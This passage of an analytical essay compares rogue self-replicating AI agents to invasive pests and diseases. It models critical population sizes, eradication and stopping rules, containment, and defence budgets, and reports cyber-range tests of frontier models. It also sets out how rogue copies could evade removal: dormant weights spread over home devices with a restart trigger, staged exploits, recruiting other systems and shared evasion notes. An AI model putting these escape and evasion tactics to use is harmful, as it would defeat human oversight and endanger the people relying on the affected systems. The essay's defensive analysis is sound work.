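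Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, tested how much such a method could add against stoats, which prey on New Zealand's native birds. A female stoat carries fertilised eggs for most of the year and can have up to 13 young, so one surviving female can start a new population. The researchers simulated Resolution Island, where managers have tried to eradicate stoats since 2008 and some remain. The simulation placed 2,353 traps at the locations of the island's actual traps, and each stoat moved every half hour during the night. In the mating season, decoys that smelled of a potential mate lured stoats away from real mates.

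The researchers chose favourable conditions for the main comparison, with only six stoats at the start and decoys every 300 metres, or about 2,300 per deployment. Traps alone eradicated the stoats within three years in 57 percent of runs, and traps with decoys did so in 64 percent. Without traps, decoys raised the figure from 2.5 to 5 percent (from 10 to 20 of 400 runs), a difference small enough that it could be luck.

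The number of stoats at the start affected the chance of eradication far more than the spacing of the decoys did. Starting with about 6 on the island instead of 11 made eradication two and a half times as likely. So even against an animal that must find a mate, the Allee effect helped only a little, and only after trapping had removed most of the population.

### A critical size for AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka derive a similar threshold for AI agents, but it comes from teamwork rather than mating. Their model divides time into intervals, each long enough for one attempt to break into computers and start new agents there. The population has *N* copies and loses a fraction μ of them in each interval. All the copies work together on one attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds κ new copies for each existing one. On average, then,

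change in *N* per interval = *N* × [κ × *p*(*N*) − μ]

The population grows if *p*(*N*) is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below. If the copies worked separately, each with the same chance of success whatever the population's size, the population would grow or shrink at the same proportional rate whether it had ten copies or a thousand. There is a critical size only because collaboration makes *p* rise with *N*.

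To work out how fast it rises, Crawley and Tanaka picture an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. More copies can search deeper, but each extra level multiplies the number of paths, so depth grows slowly. They also assume that each extra level solves a fixed share of the cases that still fail. Together these assumptions give

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*_ref) × (*N*/*N*_ref)^(−β)

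Here *p*_ref is the success rate in a test with *N*_ref copies, and β is the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

*N*_crit = *N*_ref × [(1 − *p*_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, whose attempts succeed 10 percent of the time. With μ/κ at 0.20, the population needs a 20 percent success rate to hold steady, so the tested group would die out. The collaboration gain is only 0.035, so each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4 percent. The success rate is then 12.2 percent with 32 agents, 14.3 with 64, 16.3 with 128, 18.3 with 256 and 20.3 with 512. It reaches 20 percent at about 463 agents, which is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035). A population of 500 would therefore grow, although each agent is no more capable than those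 in the test.

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that safe behaviour in a small group does not show that a large group is safe. They recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment, measure how success changes, and repeat this for each new model, because more capable agents have a lower critical size. The gap between testing and use is already wide. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but Crawley and Tanaka found that its published results for groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

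The warning is more reliable than the estimated critical size, which is very sensitive to β because β enters the formula as 1/β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers the critical size to 86, and halving it raises the critical size to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results on a test of writing software exploits and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much effort the agents put into reasoning. With the rest of the example unchanged, these values would give critical sizes from about 1,780 down to 88. Each fit used three group sizes, and the test did not involve starting new agents. Nobody has measured a critical size for a real system.

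The model also assumes that computers and credentials never become scarce and that the loss rate stays constant. The basic version assumes that doubling the number of agents doubles the useful work. In one variant, agents duplicate some of the work, and the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714. In another, useful work levels off as the group grows, and no population grows if β is below about 0.026. In a third, crowding makes large groups less effective, so only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Crawley and Tanaka point out that agents could avoid such crowding by leaving some members idle or splitting into separate groups, which a planner would presumably do.

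### Is a population below the threshold doomed?

Even within the model, a rogue AI population below its critical size shrinks only on average, so defenders can't safely push it just below that size and wait. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a success doubles the population before losses. A population of 400 is then below the critical size and shrinks by about 0.4 percent per interval on average. But it has a 20 percent chance of success in the first interval, which would add 400 copies while it lost 80, taking it to 720. Its chance of exceeding the critical size within two intervals is about 35 percent, though later failures could bring it back down.

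Applying the Allee effect to AI also requires a reason why copies would do worse when there are few of them. Copies don't need mates or suffer from inbreeding, and species that avoid these problems can spread widely. The marbled crayfish reproduces without males, and its range on Madagascar grew about a hundredfold between 2007 and 2017. Some bark beetles mate with their siblings before dispersing, and *Biological Strategies of Invasive Bark Beetles and Borers Species* reports that their group is far more common among invaders than its number of species would suggest. Identical copies do share the same flaws, however, so a method that finds one copy might find them all.

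That leaves teamwork, for which the closest parallel is animals that hunt together. Teamwork creates a critical size, below which a population tends to die out, only while a single copy succeeds too rarely to make up for losses. The steep rise in success rates in the Palisade tests suggests that this weakness may not last. A threshold could still have another cause. Sun and de Roos found one in a model with neither mating nor cooperation. Because of the timing of growth and breeding, a population in the model survived from one starting density but died out from a twentieth of it, despite ample food.

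Chance extinction does carry over. In the simplest model of random births and deaths, a population of *n* copies with R above 1 dies out with probability (1/R)^*n*. With an R of 1.5, a single escaped copy would die out two times in three, even without an Allee effect. Ten copies would die out less than 2 percent of the time, provided their fates were independent. If all ten ran on one stolen cloud account, closing the account would remove them together, so a planner would want to spread them out. Chance extinction is a good reason for defenders to act while there are very few copies, but it helps them much less against a few hundred.

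A pest population also cannot decide to lower its loss rate. Crawley and Tanaka's example becomes very different if only μ/κ changes:

| μ/κ (losses relative to what a success adds) | Critical size |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 |
| 0.15 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 463 |
| 0.25 | About 2,900 |
| 0.30 | About 21,000 |

A hundred copies would shrink in number at a loss rate of 0.20 but grow at 0.15. To reach the lower rate, they would have to cut their losses by a quarter without making their attempts less productive, perhaps by moving to machines that nobody watches closely. Trying half as often would not help, because they would add half as many copies while their losses would fall by half at most.

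They could instead stop trying. The population would then gain no new copies, but it would lose none to being caught in an attempt. If the remaining losses were 1 percent per interval, 16 copies would still number about 10 after 50 intervals. In the simulation by Anderson and colleagues, longer lives made eradicating stoats less likely because the animals had more time to find a mate, but a stoat that waits soon dies of something else. A copy does not age, and stored copies can wait without running.

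Small size may even be an advantage. If larger populations attract more attention, μ rises with *N*, which works against the benefit of teamwork. A population could then hold steady at a modest size, growing when below that size and shrinking when above it. Such a population would not dwindle, and its failure to grow would not be a sign that it was about to disappear.

Behaviour can remove an Allee threshold without any planning. Du and colleagues modelled an invading species that advances or retreats at the edge of its range to keep its density there within suitable limits. The species spread from every permitted starting population, even though growth was negative at low densities. Those populations already had the required density at the edge, so they could be small but not sparse. Crowding together would help AI copies less, because they can cooperate over long distances. The result still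 suggests that a threshold measured under one pattern of behaviour may not hold under another.

Finally, the conclusion assumes that no newcomers arrive. Anderson and colleagues treated their island as closed, although they note that stoats could still reach it from outside. Unlike a stoat, a rogue AI can recruit others. Crawley and Tanaka count recruited systems as additions, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. *The Next Ecology*, a forum essay, describes agents that sometimes pressed unrelated agents into helping them. Two hundred copies that recruited another 300 systems would pass the critical size of 463 without starting any new copies. The recruits would have to be about as capable as the originals, because the model assumes that the mix of abilities stays constant as the population grows.

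But waiting gives defenders time to patch machines, improve detection and search for the remaining copies. In the example, raising μ/κ from 0.20 to 0.25 lifts the critical size from 463 to about 2,900, so a population that was nearly large enough to grow could become far too small. Copies also do no harm while they wait, so defenders who keep a population quiet have contained it, even though they have not eliminated it.

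The delay favours the waiting copies more if they can also improve. A copy tied to one old model falls further behind as defences get better. Agents like those in *Personality Self-Replicators* are not tied to any one model, so they could wait for a stronger open-weight model, switch to it, and then need fewer partners.

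## Hidden copies and declaring victory

A population of rogue copies that has gone quiet looks the same from outside as one that has died out. Defenders who have seen nothing for a year must still decide whether to keep searching, and they risk either leaving surviving copies free to spread or wasting effort on copies that no longer exist. People who try to eradicate diseases and pests face this decision at the end of every campaign. Both fields have worked out what has to be true for eradication to succeed and how to judge whether it has.

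### What eradication requires

Dowdle's indicators for diseases are, in short, an effective intervention, a sensitive test and no reservoir outside humans. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020) gives a similar list for pest animals, based partly on attempts to eradicate human diseases. Managers must remove animals faster than the population replaces them, at every density, and no animals can arrive from outside. Every animal that could breed must be at risk from the methods in use, so a campaign will fail if some of them resist the poison or avoid the traps.

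Of the criteria for eradicating a disease, rogue AI best meets the need for an effective intervention. Switching off a machine stops any copy running on it, and few drugs stop an infection as completely. The difficulty is finding the right machine and having the authority to switch it off.

Removing copies faster than they multiply becomes harder as they become rarer. New Zealand hunters took 12 years to clear the feral goats from Raoul Island, which covers only 2,943 hectares. The survivors of each year's cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more to eat, which doubled their birth rate, so hunters had to remove twice the share of the herd to keep it shrinking. Finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days.

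Much the same would happen with AI. Scanning a million machines takes the same effort whether they hold a thousand copies or one, so the effort per copy found could rise a thousandfold. Removing a copy also leaves its machine vulnerable to the surviving copies unless defenders repair it. Those copies could recover their numbers far faster than goats, whose populations grow by about 75 percent a year after a cull.

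Newcomers can undo a campaign that has otherwise worked. Bomford and O'Brien cite 27 successful programmes against insects in California, 15 of which eradicated the same species, the oriental fruit fly. Published open weights are a permanent source of newcomers, though a file becomes a rogue AI only when something runs it as one. Similarly, pet cats are not feral, but Bomford and O'Brien think feral cats are probably impossible to eradicate wherever people keep cats as pets. A closed model that escaped once would be easier to eradicate. Scotland eradicated its muskrats, an isolated population of fewer than 5,000, while campaigns on the European mainland failed.

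Some copies may also be beyond the reach of every method in use. A network scan can't find a model file on an unplugged disk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down but that keep running unsupervised. If the agents have spread across many organisations' systems, no single party has the authority to shut them all down. Pest managers have a similar problem with private land and need laws that let their staff enter it.

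Fast copying also leaves little time to remove a copy before it makes another. *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant* (Galera, Rudak and Wódkiewicz, 2022) lists 24 factors, including the time between a seedling's appearance and its first seeds. Weeders who pull up the plant in that time prevent its offspring. In Palisade's chain of four servers, each new copy produced the next in about an hour.

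An organisation could meet all these conditions on a network it owns, but for open-weight models nobody could meet them worldwide.

### Why the last cases are the hardest

*Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) describes the endgame of a disease programme as the stage when few cases remain and the effort is too intense to continue indefinitely. The remaining infections tend to be where the programme has had least success, such as war zones, remote villages and crowded informal settlements. Each case costs more to find than the last. Donors tire of funding the programme, and parents see less reason to vaccinate children against a disease that seems to have gone.

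Low case numbers can also make the next outbreak worse. When a disease is rare, fewer people become immune by catching it, so the number of susceptible people can build up until an imported case starts a large outbreak. Klepac and colleagues cite measles in Mongolia in 2001 as an example. Companies might similarly let their monitoring and patching slip after two years without a rogue copy. An AI that can plan could wait for that lapse, while a virus would benefit from it only by luck.

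Yaws, a bacterial infection of the skin and bones, shows how hidden cases can defeat a campaign that seems to be succeeding. Penicillin injections reduced cases worldwide by 95 percent in the 1950s, but surveillance was limited and the disease returned in the 1970s, according to *Insights from quantitative and mathematical modelling on the proposed 2030 goals*. Surveys have found as many as six to ten infections without symptoms for every visible case, and these hidden infections can become infectious again for up to ten years. At those ratios, a team that treated only the visible cases would miss 86 to 91 percent of infections.

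The current strategy therefore begins by treating whole communities, as *Targeted Treatment of Yaws With Household Contact Tracing* explains. The equivalent for AI would be to erase and rebuild every machine on a network without first checking which ones are infected. This method works well even against an adversary that can plan, because hiding does not help a copy if defenders erase everything. But defenders would need clean backups and control of every machine, so the method suits a company much better than the whole internet.

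### How long to keep searching

Many eradication programmes use rules of thumb to decide when to declare success. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that managers often wait for two years without a detection for animals and three to five years for weeds. For rinderpest, a cattle disease, officials waited almost a decade after the last detected case before declaring success.

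Managers can make two mistakes. They can declare success too early, which lets survivors spread again, or they can search for too long and waste money on a pest that has gone. To balance these risks, Ramsey and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that the pest is absent with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *q* be the probability that a copy remains before the search begins, and *s* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *n* independent searches that find nothing,

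probability that a copy remains = *q*(1 − *s*)^*n* / [*q*(1 − *s*)^*n* + (1 − *q*)]

Suppose defenders start with a 50 percent probability that one copy remains, and each search has a 30 percent chance of finding it if it exists. Ten searches would all miss an existing copy with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. Ten negative searches therefore reduce the probability that a copy remains from 50 percent to about 3 percent.

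Negative searches are weak evidence when the copy can choose to hide. Suppose it hides well enough to cut each search's chance of finding it to 3 percent. Ten searches would then miss it 74 percent of the time, so ten negative results would lower the probability that it remains only to about 42 percent. Defenders would need about 117 negative searches to bring that probability down to 3 percent.

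Defenders usually wouldn't know how well a copy hides. Suppose they start with a 50 percent probability that a copy exists, and think it equally likely that each search would have a 30 percent or a 3 percent chance of finding it, depending on how well it hides. After ten searches find nothing, the probability that a copy remains is 28 percent. If one does remain, there is a 96 percent chance that it is the kind that hides well, since the searches would probably have found the other kind. Ten more searches that find nothing would lower the probability that a copy remains only to 21 percent.

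Even these figures are valid only if the searches are independent. A copy that evades a scanner once by altering its files will probably evade it again, so repeating the scan adds little. Ramsey and colleagues point out that combining detection methods works better, because an animal that avoids traps may still walk past a camera.

The starting probability also matters, so thorough removal does more than repeated searching against a copy that hides well. Ramsey and colleagues compare two islands where managers have poisoned rats, one with complete bait coverage and one with large gaps. If equally thorough searches find no rats on either, managers should still be more confident that the first island is clear. Similarly, defenders who had rebuilt every machine might start with a 10 percent probability that a copy remained. If ten searches found nothing, each with a 3 percent chance of detecting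 a remaining copy, that probability would fall to about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent for defenders who started at 50 percent.

Pest managers also benefit when survivors breed, because a larger population is easier to detect. Managers often wait for any survivors to recover and become obvious, then repeat the treatment, according to Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication*. Suppose each animal has only a 3 percent chance of being detected in each search, but the population doubles between searches. Over seven searches, a population that began with one animal gives searchers 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 chances to detect one. If the probability that an animal survived was 50 percent beforehand, seven negative searches reduce it to 2 percent. A hidden AI copy that does not multiply gives searchers only seven chances, so the probability falls only to 45 percent. Two years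 without a detection may therefore be poor evidence that a rogue AI is gone, even where it would be good evidence that rats are gone.

Even when managers are confident about each part of a large area, they should be less confident about the whole. If they are 95 percent sure that each of ten zones is clear, and errors are independent, they can be only about 60 percent sure that all ten are. With the same confidence in each of a hundred company networks, the chance that all of them are clear is below 1 percent.

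Some managers stop searching when the cost of searching plus the expected cost of a false declaration is lowest, rather than when they reach a fixed level of confidence. After ten negative searches in the first example, the next search has about a 0.8 percent chance of finding a copy, because the copy probably isn't there. For the copy that hides well, the chance is about 1.3 percent, because the search would probably miss it. Defenders might therefore stop searching at about the same point in both cases, although the well-hidden copy is 15 times as likely to remain. Stopping a nearly useless search may be sensible, but defenders should not relax their other measures just because they have stopped searching. They could spend the money on a better detection method.

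### Dormant parasites and buried seeds

Pathogens and pests can also lie dormant for long periods. *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria, can stay dormant in the liver for weeks to years before it causes another attack. No diagnostic test can identify this stage, as the review *Plasmodium vivax* notes, so health workers cannot know who carries the dormant parasite or how many people do. *Basic Research of Plasmodium vivax Biology Enabling Its Management* adds that only one class of drugs kills it at this stage.

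Weeds persist as buried seeds. *Can the soil seed bank of Rumex obtusifolius in productive grasslands* reports up to 1,000 seeds of broad-leaved dock per square metre in plots where no dock plants were growing. The seeds can survive for up to 40 years.

Witchweed, which attacks maize and sorghum, shows how long buried seeds can prolong an eradication campaign. One plant can produce 50,000 seeds that live for a decade or more, according to the Weed Science Society of America's *50-Year War Against Witchweed May Be Nearing Its Final Skirmish* (2010). Witchweed appeared in North Carolina in 1956, and Congress has funded its eradication since 1957. By 2011 the programme had cleared more than 99 percent of over 432,000 infested acres (*Overview and status of the witchweed (striga asiatica) eradication program*, 2011). Yet *2024 Witchweed Regulated Area* (2024), a map from USDA APHIS, the US plant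 and animal health agency, shows 92 sites still infested and another 154 that have been released but remain subject to surveys to confirm that no seeds are left.

The timing of dormancy in these cases does not depend on whether anyone is searching. *Evaluation of techniques to break seed dormancy in Redroot pigweed (Amaranthus retroflexus)* describes how seeds respond to conditions such as temperature, light and moisture, and the dormant malaria parasite survives seasons without mosquitoes. Managers can therefore measure how long dormancy lasts and plan for it. *A Weibull distribution-based method for estimating seed longevity in Solanum rostratum* estimates that the seeds of this invasive weed in the nightshade family survive for just under ten years, and warns that managers who overlook their longevity may relax their efforts too soon. If managers prevent new seeds and keep watch for longer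 than the old ones can survive, the weed will not return from those seeds.

A rogue AI could time its return to defenders' actions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that divides its weights among many home devices and leaves a program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that emergency measures are ending, the program restarts the model with a prompt prepared in advance. The program does not need to be intelligent, because the AI did the planning before it went dormant.

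The plan would have practical weaknesses. Suppose the AI divides the model into 20 pieces and stores each on ten devices, and a quarter of the remaining devices break or are retired each year. After five years, each piece has a 93 percent chance of surviving on at least one device, but the chance that all 20 survive is only about 25 percent. The AI could use more devices or have the monitoring program replace lost pieces, but either would give defenders more activity to notice. The monitoring program also has to run somewhere, which makes it easier to detect than an inactive file. A complete copy of the model on one private disk would avoid some of these problems, but somebody or something would have to start it again.

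In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems had shown the ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. The replication experiments since then have shown a much greater ability to spread but did not test whether a copy could lie dormant for months and then return. Defenders should therefore treat planned dormancy as a serious possibility without assuming that an AI could do it reliably.

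### Containing an incident before ending the threat

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a rogue AI into two stages. Containment stops the incident by cutting off what the AI depends on, such as data centres, networks and power. This stage can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as it can no longer operate freely. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger, and has to happen before anyone relaxes containment.

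The order matters because containment may leave the conditions for another outbreak intact. Suppose emergency measures cut R from 2 to 0.5. After six generations, 1,000 copies fall to about 16. If defenders then lift the measures and R returns to 2, there will be 1,000 copies again six generations later. The measures gain time, but that time has lasting value only if defenders use it to find the last 16 copies or repair the weaknesses that let them spread.

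Diseases can return when control ends too early, even though pathogens cannot plan. Klepac and colleagues report that this happened with both rinderpest and foot-and-mouth disease after officials stopped vaccination. An adversary that can plan makes the problem worse because it can wait for defenders to run out of patience. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include shutting down power, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The pressure to restore services would be enormous, and he expects a contained AI to stay hidden while that pressure grew.

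If several AI systems have accidentally fallen into a harmful pattern by reacting to one another, disabling the mechanism that connects them might be enough to stop it. A deliberate adversary is harder to remove. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" to check them, and notes that replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the adversary is gone, but at very high cost.

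Defenders could also restore services in stages, rebuilding each network before reconnecting it. A failure would then be easier to contain than if all services were restored at once, and defenders would depend less on proving that no copy had survived anywhere. Pest managers already clear large areas one zone at a time, and Ramsey and colleagues stress that surveillance should continue in the cleared zones.

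### Whether physical limits help the searchers

One objection is that a powerful AI cannot hide easily because it needs so much equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. But to run at a useful speed, it has to fit in fast memory, which would take at least 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors. Together, these draw about nine kilowatts at full load. Uploading the file over a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take more than four and a half days.

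An agent without such hardware has to rent it or send its requests to a company that runs models. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* and concluded that traffic to these few providers is the most reliable structural place to look for rogue agents with frontier-level abilities. They also found that rogue use is hard to distinguish from ordinary automated traffic. The more an agent runs on its own machines, the fewer traces it leaves for outsiders to find.

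Physical limits therefore help most against running copies of strong models, which could also do the most harm. They help less against weaker models, such as the one Anthropic's researchers ran on cheap television boxes. They do almost nothing to reveal a stored file, which needs no processor, power or bandwidth until something runs it.

Defenders who can't find every file can still watch the places with enough hardware to run a dangerous model, and secure them against intruders. This approach favours containment over eradication and works best while there are few such places. If smaller models reach the same abilities, as Zhou and Freeman expect, defenders will have to watch many more machines.

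## Evolving resistance and planning ahead

A defence that works this year may not work next year. Insects have become resistant to one insecticide after another, and bacteria to one antibiotic after another, without trying to. Farmers and doctors have learned to slow this down with methods that exploit the limits of evolution, but an AI that can plan doesn't have all of those limits.

### How resistance evolves

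Resistance starts with variation. Bacteria make occasional errors when they copy their DNA, and in a large population a few cells happen to have a feature that protects them from a drug, such as a pump that expels it. These cells often exist before anyone uses the drug. The drug kills most of the other cells, and the survivors pass the feature on. Over enough generations, their descendants replace the population the drug killed.

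Suppose one organism in 100 million is resistant, and resistant organisms double relative to the others in each generation of treatment. They become the majority after 27 generations, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. This takes about 14 hours for bacteria that divide every half hour and nine years for an insect with three generations a year.

Resistance becomes common only after people start to use a measure. This matters to defenders because a new drug usually works well at first, and doctors who test patient samples can notice resistance while it is still rare.

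Resistance can also be hard to evolve when it needs two genetic changes and the first is harmful by itself. If cells with only the first change leave 10 percent fewer descendants per generation, then after 20 generations their line is 12 percent of the size it would otherwise have reached. Natural selection does not favor a harmful change because it could be useful later, so a population seldom acquires both changes unless the second happens to follow quickly.

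Combining measures works because the probabilities of escaping each one multiply if they are independent. If one cell in 10⁸ can survive drug A and one in 10⁸ can survive drug B, only one in 10¹⁶ can survive both. An infection of 10¹⁰ cells would contain about 100 that could survive drug A, but the chance that any cell could survive both drugs would be about one in a million. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once.

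The drugs have to overlap in time. If a doctor gives drug A alone, the 100 survivors can grow back to 10¹⁰ cells, all resistant to A. About 100 of those would also resist B, so B would then fail too.

The escapes also have to be independent, and in nature they sometimes aren't. If one cell in 10¹⁰ has a pump that expels both drugs, the infection contains one such cell on average, and the figure of one in a million is far too low.

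### What a planner can do differently

Bacteria become resistant to a drug only after enormous numbers of them die. A rogue AI could buy a security product, install it on its own machine and try ways past it until one worked. A thousand failed attempts would use some computing time, and the defenders would learn nothing from them. By the time the defenders first saw the new method, it would already work, so they would lose the early period in which a new measure can usually be relied on.

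This makes secrecy useful in a way it isn't in medicine. Keeping a drug's formula secret doesn't slow resistance, but an AI can't rehearse against a detection method it doesn't know about and can't reproduce.

Planning also lets an AI take intermediate steps that set it back at first. It can spend a month of computing time on a tool that is useless until the last day, because it expects the eventual benefit to outweigh the loss. During that month, however, the copy doing the work isn't earning money or starting new copies. Defenders can therefore discourage some attacks by making the preparation longer or more expensive, but they can no longer assume that an initial setback will rule out an attack.

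An adversary that plans can also hold abilities back. When a laboratory exposes bacteria to an antibiotic, the resistant cells grow, which shows that they are resistant. Some bacteria switch on a resistance gene only when the drug is present, but exposure to the drug still reveals it. But an AI with three ways into a network could use one until defenders closed it, then the second, then the third. After each repair, the defenders would see the attacks stop and might reasonably conclude that they had solved the problem.

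AI copies can also share what they learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of change in AI, which it calls Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed. In Lamarckian evolution, offspring inherit what a parent learned during its life, but even that is slow compared with sending a message. Suppose one of 1,000 copies finds a way past a scanner. If only its descendants know the trick, and they double every three days while the other copies hold steady, it takes 30 days for the informed copies to outnumber the rest. If the copy posts a note that the others read, they could all know within a minute. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a test in which one agent left written instructions for other agents running the same test.

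Bacteria can pass resistance genes to their neighbours, sometimes to other species, so TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* oversimplifies when it contrasts AI with nature, "where each organism must evolve solutions on its own". But a gene that protects against one drug does not help a bacterium work out how to survive the next. An AI can share more than this by writing a note that explains why a trick worked, so its readers can adapt the trick to a different scanner.

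### When layers of defence stop multiplying

The argument for combining measures is the one most weakened by an adversary that can plan. Two barriers that each stop 99 attempts in 100 should together stop all but one in 10,000 if they fail independently. But an adversary might steal an administrator's password that opens both. If one attempt in 1,000 obtains one, about 11 in 10,000 get through. A third barrier that accepts the same password would hardly help, but a physical gap in the network would help a good deal because it fails for different reasons.

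An intruder also gains more from partial success than a bacterium does. A bacterium that can survive drug A but not drug B dies when a patient takes both, so it leaves no descendants that could evolve resistance to B. An intruder that gets past the first barrier can often stay there while it studies the second. If one attempt in 100 succeeds at each barrier, the intruder needs about 200 attempts on average to get past both. If defenders send it back to the start after every failed attempt at the second barrier, it needs about 10,100.

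Both figures assume that the intruder doesn't improve with practice, but a planner would. Even so, defenders gain a lot from detecting and removing intruders, because that makes a partial escape nearly useless. Drug combinations have this advantage automatically, while computer networks have it only if a person or an automatic system is watching and responds.

### The hardened network test

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that models can find routes nobody laid out for them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Designers of such tests usually plant at least one weakness that leads to the goal, but here they planted none. The network passed a review of its security design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and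 the models received an objective but no further guidance.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent could still succeed in 12 runs out of 12, but that rate would hardly change the conclusion.

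The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. That was presumably one of its faster runs, because Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up answers. They formed hypotheses, tested them and combined what they learned from different parts of the network. Much of this work could bring no reward until the final steps succeeded, so it is a fair example of crossing a disadvantageous intermediate stage.

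The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. Help Net Security adds that one of the usual Windows protections was off, that the software lacked the latest patches, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

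With no active defenders, nothing forced a model to start over after a partial success, so it could deal with the layers one at a time. The result is strong evidence that a model can find new routes through fixed defences, but much weaker evidence about defences that respond.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, supports the same conclusion. On individual tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks in evading detection, they averaged 52 and 51 percent respectively. GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if evasion is improving more slowly than attack, watching for intruders will keep more of its value than a fixed barrier will.

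Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the AISI result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the test network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. Both views can be true, because the models may be more capable than the test showed, and a monitored network is also harder to attack than the test network.

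The condition about safeguards may not last. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities during 2027, because they trail the leading models by four to six months. Anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so a rogue AI built on such a model might have none. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to expose fewer systems to the internet. Against an adversary that can plan, reducing exposure protects for longer than faster fixes, because it also removes routes of attack that nobody has discovered yet.

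### Random threats and strategic ones

Defenders with a limited budget must also decide what to protect, and the best choice depends on whether the threat picks its target. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved this problem for sites where each unit of spending reduces the possible loss by a fixed amount. If the threat strikes at random, defenders should concentrate on the sites where spending achieves most, but if a strategic adversary chooses the target, they should spread the budget to reduce the loss at whichever sites are most vulnerable. Dividing the budget proportionally is common in practice but is not optimal in either case.

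Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100 at a data centre and 60 at a hospital network. Defenders have ten units of resources, and each unit cuts the loss by 10 at the data centre or by 4 at the hospitals.

| Units for data centre and hospitals | Loss if data centre is hit | Loss if hospitals are hit | Average loss at even odds | Loss to a strategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
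| 6.25 and 3.75, in proportion to possible losses | 37.5 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| 5.7 and 4.3, to make the losses equal | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

If a coin toss decides which site is hit, defenders should spend everything on the data centre. They then lose 30 on average. A strategist would simply attack the hospitals and cause a loss of 60. To find the safest division, let *x* be the number of units for the data centre and set the two losses equal:

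100 − 10*x* = 60 − 4(10 − *x*)

This gives *x* = 80/14, or about 5.7, and a loss of about 43 wherever the attack falls. Compared with concentrating on the data centre, this allocation raises the average loss by 13 if attacks are random and lowers the loss by 17 if the attacker chooses targets strategically.

Defenders may not know which kind of threat they face. To minimise their average loss, they should concentrate on the data centre if they think the chance of a strategist is below 3 in 7, or about 43 percent, and equalise the losses between the two sites if they think it is higher. Concentrating on the data centre leaves them exposed to a strategist even if they keep the budget secret, because the strategist can guess that they will protect the most valuable site first, and can then attack the other one.

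Some spending helps against both kinds of threat. Tested backups, for example, are useful after an attack, a flood or a careless deletion. Zhuang and Bier (2007) discuss this "all-hazards" approach to disasters and terrorism. They note that it does not explicitly consider how a terrorist would respond and tends to favour emergency response over prevention. A hospital with good backups should therefore still consider whether an attacker would target them first.

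An evolving pest eventually finds the weak site too. Suppose 1,000 insects land in each of two fields, and their number halves every generation in the sprayed field and doubles in the unsprayed one. After five generations, the sprayed field has about 31 insects and the unsprayed field has 32,000, although no insect compared the fields. A farmer can see the shift and respond after the first or second generation, but a planner's first attack may already be on the weak site.

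### Pests that learn

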